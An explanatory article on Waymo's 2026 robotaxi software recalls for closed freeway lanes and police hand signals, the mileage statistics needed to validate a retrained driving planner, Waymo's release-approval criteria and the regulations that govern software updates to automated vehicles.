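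A monitor that detects every cone can still let the car cross the row if it treats each cone as a separate obstacle. A car of width w that crosses a row of cones at an angle θ sweeps over a length w/sin θ of the row. For example, a car 2 metres wide that is travelling at 10 m/s in slow traffic and drifting sideways at 1 m/s has sin θ = 0.1, so it sweeps over 20 metres of the row. If the cones are 30 metres apart, it can pass between two of them with half a metre to spare on each side. At 25 m/s with the same sideways drift, it would sweep over 50 metres and hit at least one cone. A collision check could therefore block the crossing at normal freeway speed but allow it in a traffic jam, when there is most reason to change lanes.

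A better monitor would join neighbouring cones into a continuous barrier. It would need to handle gaps where a cone has fallen over, and cones that direct traffic along the shoulder or onto the other side of the road, either of which may lie outside M. In that case, a map-based check would reject the correct trajectory, and a fallback that follows the mapped lane could take the car into the roadworks. The monitor therefore has to be able to add temporary road as well as remove closed road.

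A police officer directing traffic can override a traffic light in the same way. One of Waymo's two November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for officers' hand signals at junctions. A check that covers only the light will let a car go on green even when an officer is signaling it to stop.

### The June remedy and the November recalls

Waymo installed the June update between 16 and 29 June. Its robotaxis began returning to freeways on 25 June, and to Bay Area freeways about five weeks later, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

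The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones. Wilkins (2026) quotes this sequence from the recall filing, 26E086, in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

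Another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

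Waymo filed both recalls on 19 November. It had already installed a fix for the hand signals but was still working on one for the closed lanes. Rivers gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the figure from the June recall and probably a mix-up. The June recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving, whereas the November recalls also cover the sixth generation. On 30 November, freeway service was still suspended and the closed-lane recall had no final remedy.

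These events show that the June update did not solve the problem, but they do not show whether it helped. Waymo listed 13 entries into closed lanes in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The spring count is a minimum because the filing also refers to "other events", and freeway driving was restricted for part of that period. The two counts cannot be converted to comparable rates without the number of freeway miles driven or, better, the number of closures the cars encountered.

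The entries also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. All the cars run similar software, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next one to arrive will probably fail too. Seven entries may represent only one or two difficult closures, which makes the counts weaker evidence of how often the software fails. Waymo could quickly limit such repeats by telling the rest of the fleet to avoid a closed lane once the first car has entered it.

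In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, published after the June recall, Koopman argues that the company has repeatedly relied on quick fixes that did not hold, and notes that it took no apparent action immediately after the Phoenix event of 11 April. The five entries eight days later and the three after the November update support that criticism. Waymo calls its November recalls standard steps in a rigorous safety process and reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. But 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to about 24 per cent per entry, even if the entries were independent.

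Confirming that a quick fix has worked takes longer than making it. Eight incidents in 37 days is about 1.5 a week. If incidents were independent and freeway mileage stayed the same, two weeks without an incident would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen, and 20 weeks would show that it had fallen by at least 90 per cent. Both periods would be longer if incidents cluster. The fleet would also have to drive near real road crews to provide this evidence, which is a strong reason to rebuild the known closures in simulation first.

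### Keeping the cars away

The expected number of times the cars enter a closure is the number of closures they encounter multiplied by the probability of entering each one. Retraining can lower that probability, but how much is uncertain until the developer has tested the new version. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents encounters with closed freeway lanes, so the expected number of entries into those lanes is zero whatever the probability is.

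A restriction is also much quicker to put in place than a software update. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo limited driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. The final flood remedy was still under development on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). After the Bay Area incidents, the freeway restriction took one day, while the software update took 29 days to reach the first cars and 42 to reach the last.

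To retrain a planner for closed lanes, a developer has to collect or simulate examples, train the network, check for regressions in ordinary driving and install the new version. If the network underestimates how often a lane is closed because its perception misses the cones, the developer also has to update perception. A restriction only requires the routing software to leave out certain roads, which engineers can verify by searching the planned routes for freeway segments. The planner's weights stay the same, so earlier evidence about how it drives on the remaining roads is still valid.

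However, a restriction works only if the danger is known in advance. Forecasts can predict heavy rain, but not a burst water main on a dry day. Advance notice of roadworks could have kept the cars in Phoenix off the closed ramps. In the Bay Area, cars entered from an adjacent open lane, so a restriction would have had to specify the closed lane or cover that whole stretch of freeway. An emergency closure may not be listed until after the first cars arrive.

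Broad restrictions avoid that difficulty but reduce service. They can also move some of the risk to city streets, because a trip that would have used the freeway may now take a route with more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's cars have a good safety record on such streets, so the restrictions may well be worthwhile, but we can't determine that from the freeway incidents alone.

While the restriction keeps its fleet off freeways, Waymo also cannot collect new driverless encounters with closed freeway lanes for its outer loop. It can still use recordings of cars that entered closed lanes, simulate closures and send out cars with safety drivers. The recordings show what the software got wrong, but retraining also needs examples of closures that the cars handled correctly. Otherwise a planner may learn to avoid every cone, including those marking the lane it should use.

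## Approving a new software release

Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its driving software is safe enough for the fleet, and it had approved the software in all of the recalls before the cars used it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo applies. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company carries out this review before any major advance, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new service area or a new type of vehicle. A retrained planner would normally require this review.

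### Absence of unreasonable risk

In car-industry standards, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after the developer has taken safety measures. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) takes its definition of unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, where it means a risk that society would judge unacceptable in the given context. A release passes if its residual risk is below that level. Passing reflects a judgement about how much risk people should accept and does not guarantee that the release is safe.

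Developers make the judgement testable by choosing acceptance criteria and setting a target for each. A criterion might be that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and its target might be a predicted rate below two per million miles. Waymo has published its criteria without the targets, so outsiders can see what the company measures but not which result would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must agree on the metrics before they can set minimum values.

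### The twelve criteria

Several criteria draw on more than one kind of evidence, so the grouping below is approximate.

| Main evidence | Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering analysis | System safety | Whether engineers have found the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each requirement, and the risk of those it doesn't pass |
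| Test scenarios | Collision avoidance | How well the car avoids conflicts that other road users start |
| | High severity | How the car handles situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Driving logs and simulation | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against human drivers and earlier releases |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
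| | Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Known problems and field reports | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each bug |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | New problems on the road, and whether to suspend service |

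For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the car with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. The car can do better than, as well as or worse than the model in each scenario, but its total score for each group of scenarios must reach a minimum. An update can therefore pass a group while failing scenarios that the deployed version handled. The predicted-collision criterion partly compensates for this because it requires Waymo to look for regressions against earlier releases.

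Each method has an owner, who reports on the release. A committee of senior staff then makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. They set the targets before each evaluation, which makes the targets harder to relax once the results are in. The criteria have no formal ranking, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

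The Board also decides how to deploy the release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, and distribute that mileage unevenly among cities. A mileage cap limits the expected number of crashes even if the predicted crash rate is wrong.

Waymo counts some evidence from earlier releases if it is still relevant to how the new release behaves. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence can give less confidence, but they don't publish a rule for how much of it to keep.

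### An imagined planner update

Suppose that a developer retrains its planner to pass stopped delivery vans with less hesitation. (The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's fleet drives.)

The developer first runs the old and new versions in closed loop on the same 20,000 simulated encounters. The new version passes 40 that the old one failed and fails 12 that the old one passed. That split is far too uneven to be due to chance, so the update is better on average. But five of the 12 regressions involve a cyclist overtaking the car as the car pulls out around the van. The developer adds examples with cyclists, retrains, and repeats the whole comparison, because the second retraining may have broken something else. This time there are four regressions with nothing obvious in common, and the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable.

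The release then goes to 5 per cent of the cars, which drive 200,000 miles in a week. The old version braked hard 20 times per 100,000 miles on the same streets, so the developer expects about 40 events. It counts 65, an excess that would very rarely occur by chance. Recordings show cars starting to pass a van and then braking for oncoming traffic, because drivers in the simulator had yielded more readily than real ones do. The developer halts the rollout and reinstalls the old version.

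Waymo's guidelines include deploying in phases according to a plan set in advance, adding monitoring during the rollout, and suspending some or all service. They do not mention reinstalling an earlier release, so the rollback here is an assumption.

A rollback is attractive because the developer already has evidence about the old version. However, if the release also changed the perception software, the old planner may receive unfamiliar inputs unless the developer restores the old perception software too. A rollback also brings back every fault the release fixed. If the release contained a recall remedy, the developer would do better to keep the release and restrict where the cars drive until a corrected version is ready.

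### How many miles a comparison takes

Road driving gives the most realistic evidence about a release, but collecting it is slow. The 3/n bound for test runs without a collision also applies to miles. If crashes occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λ = ln 20/n ≈ 3/n. A million miles without a crash therefore supports a rate below three per million. To show that a release causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death. At 4 million miles a week, that takes nearly a year and a half, and if the software is updated during that time, the earlier miles may no longer count.

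Comparing two releases also takes many miles. If the old release averages one event per million miles and the new one averages two, their expected counts after m million miles each are m and 2m. These are Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean, so the difference between them has a mean of m and a standard deviation of √(m + 2m) = √(3m).

A two-sided 5 per cent test counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For the observed difference to clear that line 80 per cent of the time, its mean has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. This requires

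m = (1.96 + 0.84) √(3m), so m = 3 × 2.80² ≈ 24.

Each release thus has to drive about 24 million miles, by which time the old one will have had about 24 events and the new one about 47. Rarer events need proportionally more miles. With the rates in Waymo's latest crash figures, detecting a doubling would take:

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles needed on each release | Time for the whole fleet at 4 million miles a week |
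|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 35 million | 9 weeks |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 81 million | 20 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 2.1 billion | 10 years |

Even if the old release has driven enough miles to assess its safety, the new one starts with none. If Waymo released a new version every month, each would drive about 17 million miles, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of all injury crashes. The problem will grow if Waymo releases versions more often. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists shortening the training cycle, so that models "always learn from the latest driving data", among the main challenges for the company's machine-learning systems.

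### What milder events and simulation add

Milder events such as hard braking happen more often than crashes, so changes in their rate can be detected in fewer miles. If hard braking occurs 100 times per million miles, detecting a doubling takes about 240,000 miles on each release, which Waymo's fleet drives in half a day. But hard braking may not rise and fall with crashes, because a planner that brakes too late could brake hard less often and crash more. Hard braking also doesn't capture errors such as driving smoothly past a stopped school bus or down an empty closed lane. Because hard braking clusters in bad weather and heavy traffic, the comparison needs more than 240,000 miles per release, and the two releases should drive in similar conditions.

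Simulation is faster than road testing and allows a fairer comparison of releases. Both releases can meet the same cyclist at the same junction, which removes most of the difference that chance would cause on the road. Waymo also simulates how near misses would have unfolded if no safety driver or other road user had intervened, and includes the resulting collisions in its predicted rate. This yields more evidence from each mile of testing if the simulated people behave realistically and the perception errors resemble those of the real system. Running more simulations reduces statistical error but doesn't correct wrong assumptions in the simulator.

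A developer needs both simulation and road testing. Simulation can let the developer reject a bad release in a day, and the first road miles can show whether the simulator predicted common events correctly. If it predicted 40 hard-braking events and the cars had 65, its prediction of fatal crashes is less trustworthy too.

### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

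| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires, and the human figures come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

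The reduction in serious injuries implies that Waymo had about three crashes causing such injuries, where human drivers would have had 58. Because that count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, though even 85 per cent would be a very good result.

The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but this difference is too small to mean much.

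Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates considered an earlier version of these data incomplete and questioned how Waymo presents its technology to the public. The method does not adjust for time of day, and it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car caused two other vehicles to collide. Its benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a fair measure of replacing today's traffic but a low standard for a new machine. However, Waymo publishes the underlying data, so critics can redo the calculation, and its methods have been peer reviewed. These limitations seem unlikely to overturn a difference this large.

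### Faults that a good average can hide

The crash record covers many releases, so a new release changes it slowly. Suppose the latest version drove 17 million of the 271 million miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes. That would add about 11 crashes to the 183, and the published reduction would fall from 82 to 81 per cent.

A fault that affects only one kind of situation is even harder to detect. If an update doubles the risk in situations that account for 1 per cent of injury crashes, the overall injury-crash rate rises by 1 per cent. By the same calculation as before, detecting that rise would require about 235 billion miles on each release, which would take Waymo's current fleet more than a thousand years to drive.

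The recalls show that a fleet can have an excellent crash record and a serious new fault at the same time. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so it did not raise the crash rate. The cars also entered closed freeway lanes, but the comparison excludes freeways.

Counting successes per encounter works much better because it excludes miles on which the situation never arose. Waymo's rules-of-the-road criterion allows this, but the company has not said whether it set a separate target for school buses when it approved the August 2025 release.

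### The law after retraining

Nobody has settled internationally how much a planner can change before it needs a new approval. In December 2026, the main rules stood as follows:

| Rule | Status | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | In force since January 2021 in countries that apply it | Fresh or extended approval if an approved characteristic changes; otherwise mostly internal records |
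| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Probably notification of the approval authority, which would decide whether the existing approval still holds |
| US federal law | In force | No approval or advance notice; a recall report if the company finds a safety defect |
| California's permit rules | In force | Approval for a wider area or new driving conditions; apparently no separate approval of each version |

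Regulation 156 covers software updates to all kinds of vehicles. Its definition of an update, reproduced in Glama's *UN R156*, includes changes to configuration parameters, so new network weights should count. The manufacturer has to work out whether an update affects anything an authority has approved, such as steering, and record its reasoning. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that inspectors assess compliance by auditing this process.

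Software that matters for an approval carries an identification number, which changes when an update needs a new or extended approval. In an example from Zastrow (2021), the manufacturer tells the authorities the number of the software it may install on cars already on the road, and inspectors can later check that number. Manufacturers that do not store the number on the vehicle must instead declare each new software version, according to the copy of the regulation on Lexploria, a legal research site. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a 2026 proposal to drop this declaration.

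Regulation 185 deals with automated driving itself. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the text on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel global technical regulation, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect. (In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already provides for the approval of fully automated vehicles.)

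According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits software that changes often, but it does not settle how to treat updates. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group that drafted the rules listed "system updates and thresholds" as a future topic. Final amendments may not be ready until January 2029. Late in 2026, Japan collected governments' and companies' views on end-to-end driving, including retraining. The common view was that Regulation 185 generally works for end-to-end systems, though Japan did not rule out amendments.

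The United States does not take part in the approval system behind Regulation 185. It has joined the agreement behind the parallel global regulation, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country has to adopt those rules into its own law. Under federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, none of which tests how a planner drives. If a company decides that its software has a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. A company therefore decides for itself whether to retrain a planner to merge more smoothly, but retraining that repairs a safety defect is part of a recall.

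California requires companies to have a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles for driverless service and to get approval before they expand to new areas or kinds of road. The state's 2018 deployment rules did not require approval of every software version. The department proposed a broad revision in 2025, so companies may now face stricter duties after a software change. The department can also restrict a permit when something goes wrong, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November.

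### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary standard published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and fills in some of what the law leaves out. Under it, developers should monitor a model in service and re-examine the argument for its safety when the model or its surroundings change. For a retrained planner, that means checking the new training data, testing the new weights and confirming that the whole vehicle still drives safely.

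UL 4600 centres on the safety case for a particular use and environment. After a change, the developer has to work out which parts of the safety case are affected and update them. Suppose a safety case contains three claims: that the brakes can deliver 8 m/s², that the planner yields to cyclists when turning right, and that the safety monitor rarely has to step in. New planner weights don't affect the evidence for the brakes. But the developer needs to repeat the cyclist tests and measure again how often the monitor intervenes, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

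Neither standard sets a required number of test miles or a pass mark for a retrained planner. A developer can follow both and still choose a weak target, so it matters who reviews the safety argument.

### Company approval or independent tests

Waymo proposed in 2021 that manufacturers should begin by certifying their own safety cases. This is reasonable because the developer has the logs, the simulator and the engineers who know what changed, and can stop a rollout within hours. Developers would also be tempted to train for a fixed public test, which would make a good score weaker evidence of performance in other situations. Waymo tries to limit bias by giving the safety case to a team separate from the people who run the tests and adding another internal reviewer.

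The people who approve a Waymo release all work for the company, which gains from releasing the software. Because Waymo keeps its targets private, outsiders can't tell whether a release passed comfortably or barely. The process also missed the school-bus fault, which a simple test could have exposed. This shows that good internal procedures can miss a violation of an ordinary traffic rule, though one failure among many releases doesn't show that the process is generally poor.

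Under the UN's draft guidance, the manufacturer does most of the testing, and an assessor then chooses some scenarios to confirm the results on a track or in simulation. Before approval, the manufacturer must find the cause of any collision in these tests and, if the driving system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem.

Independent testers could run the old and new versions on a changing set of unpublished scenarios with school buses, police officers, floods and closed lanes. They would not need to drive 24 million miles for each release, which would be infeasible. The scenarios would catch some faults that the developer had not thought to test for, at little cost. But if the testers used the developer's own simulator, its errors would affect their results too, so at least some of the scenarios should come from recordings made by someone other than the developer.

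The main practical objection to compulsory review is that it delays urgent repairs. A two-week review of Waymo's school-bus hotfix, for example, would have left the faulty version on the road for longer. Regulators could let companies release urgent repairs before the independent tests, with temporary limits on where the cars drive, and keep the full review for releases that can wait.
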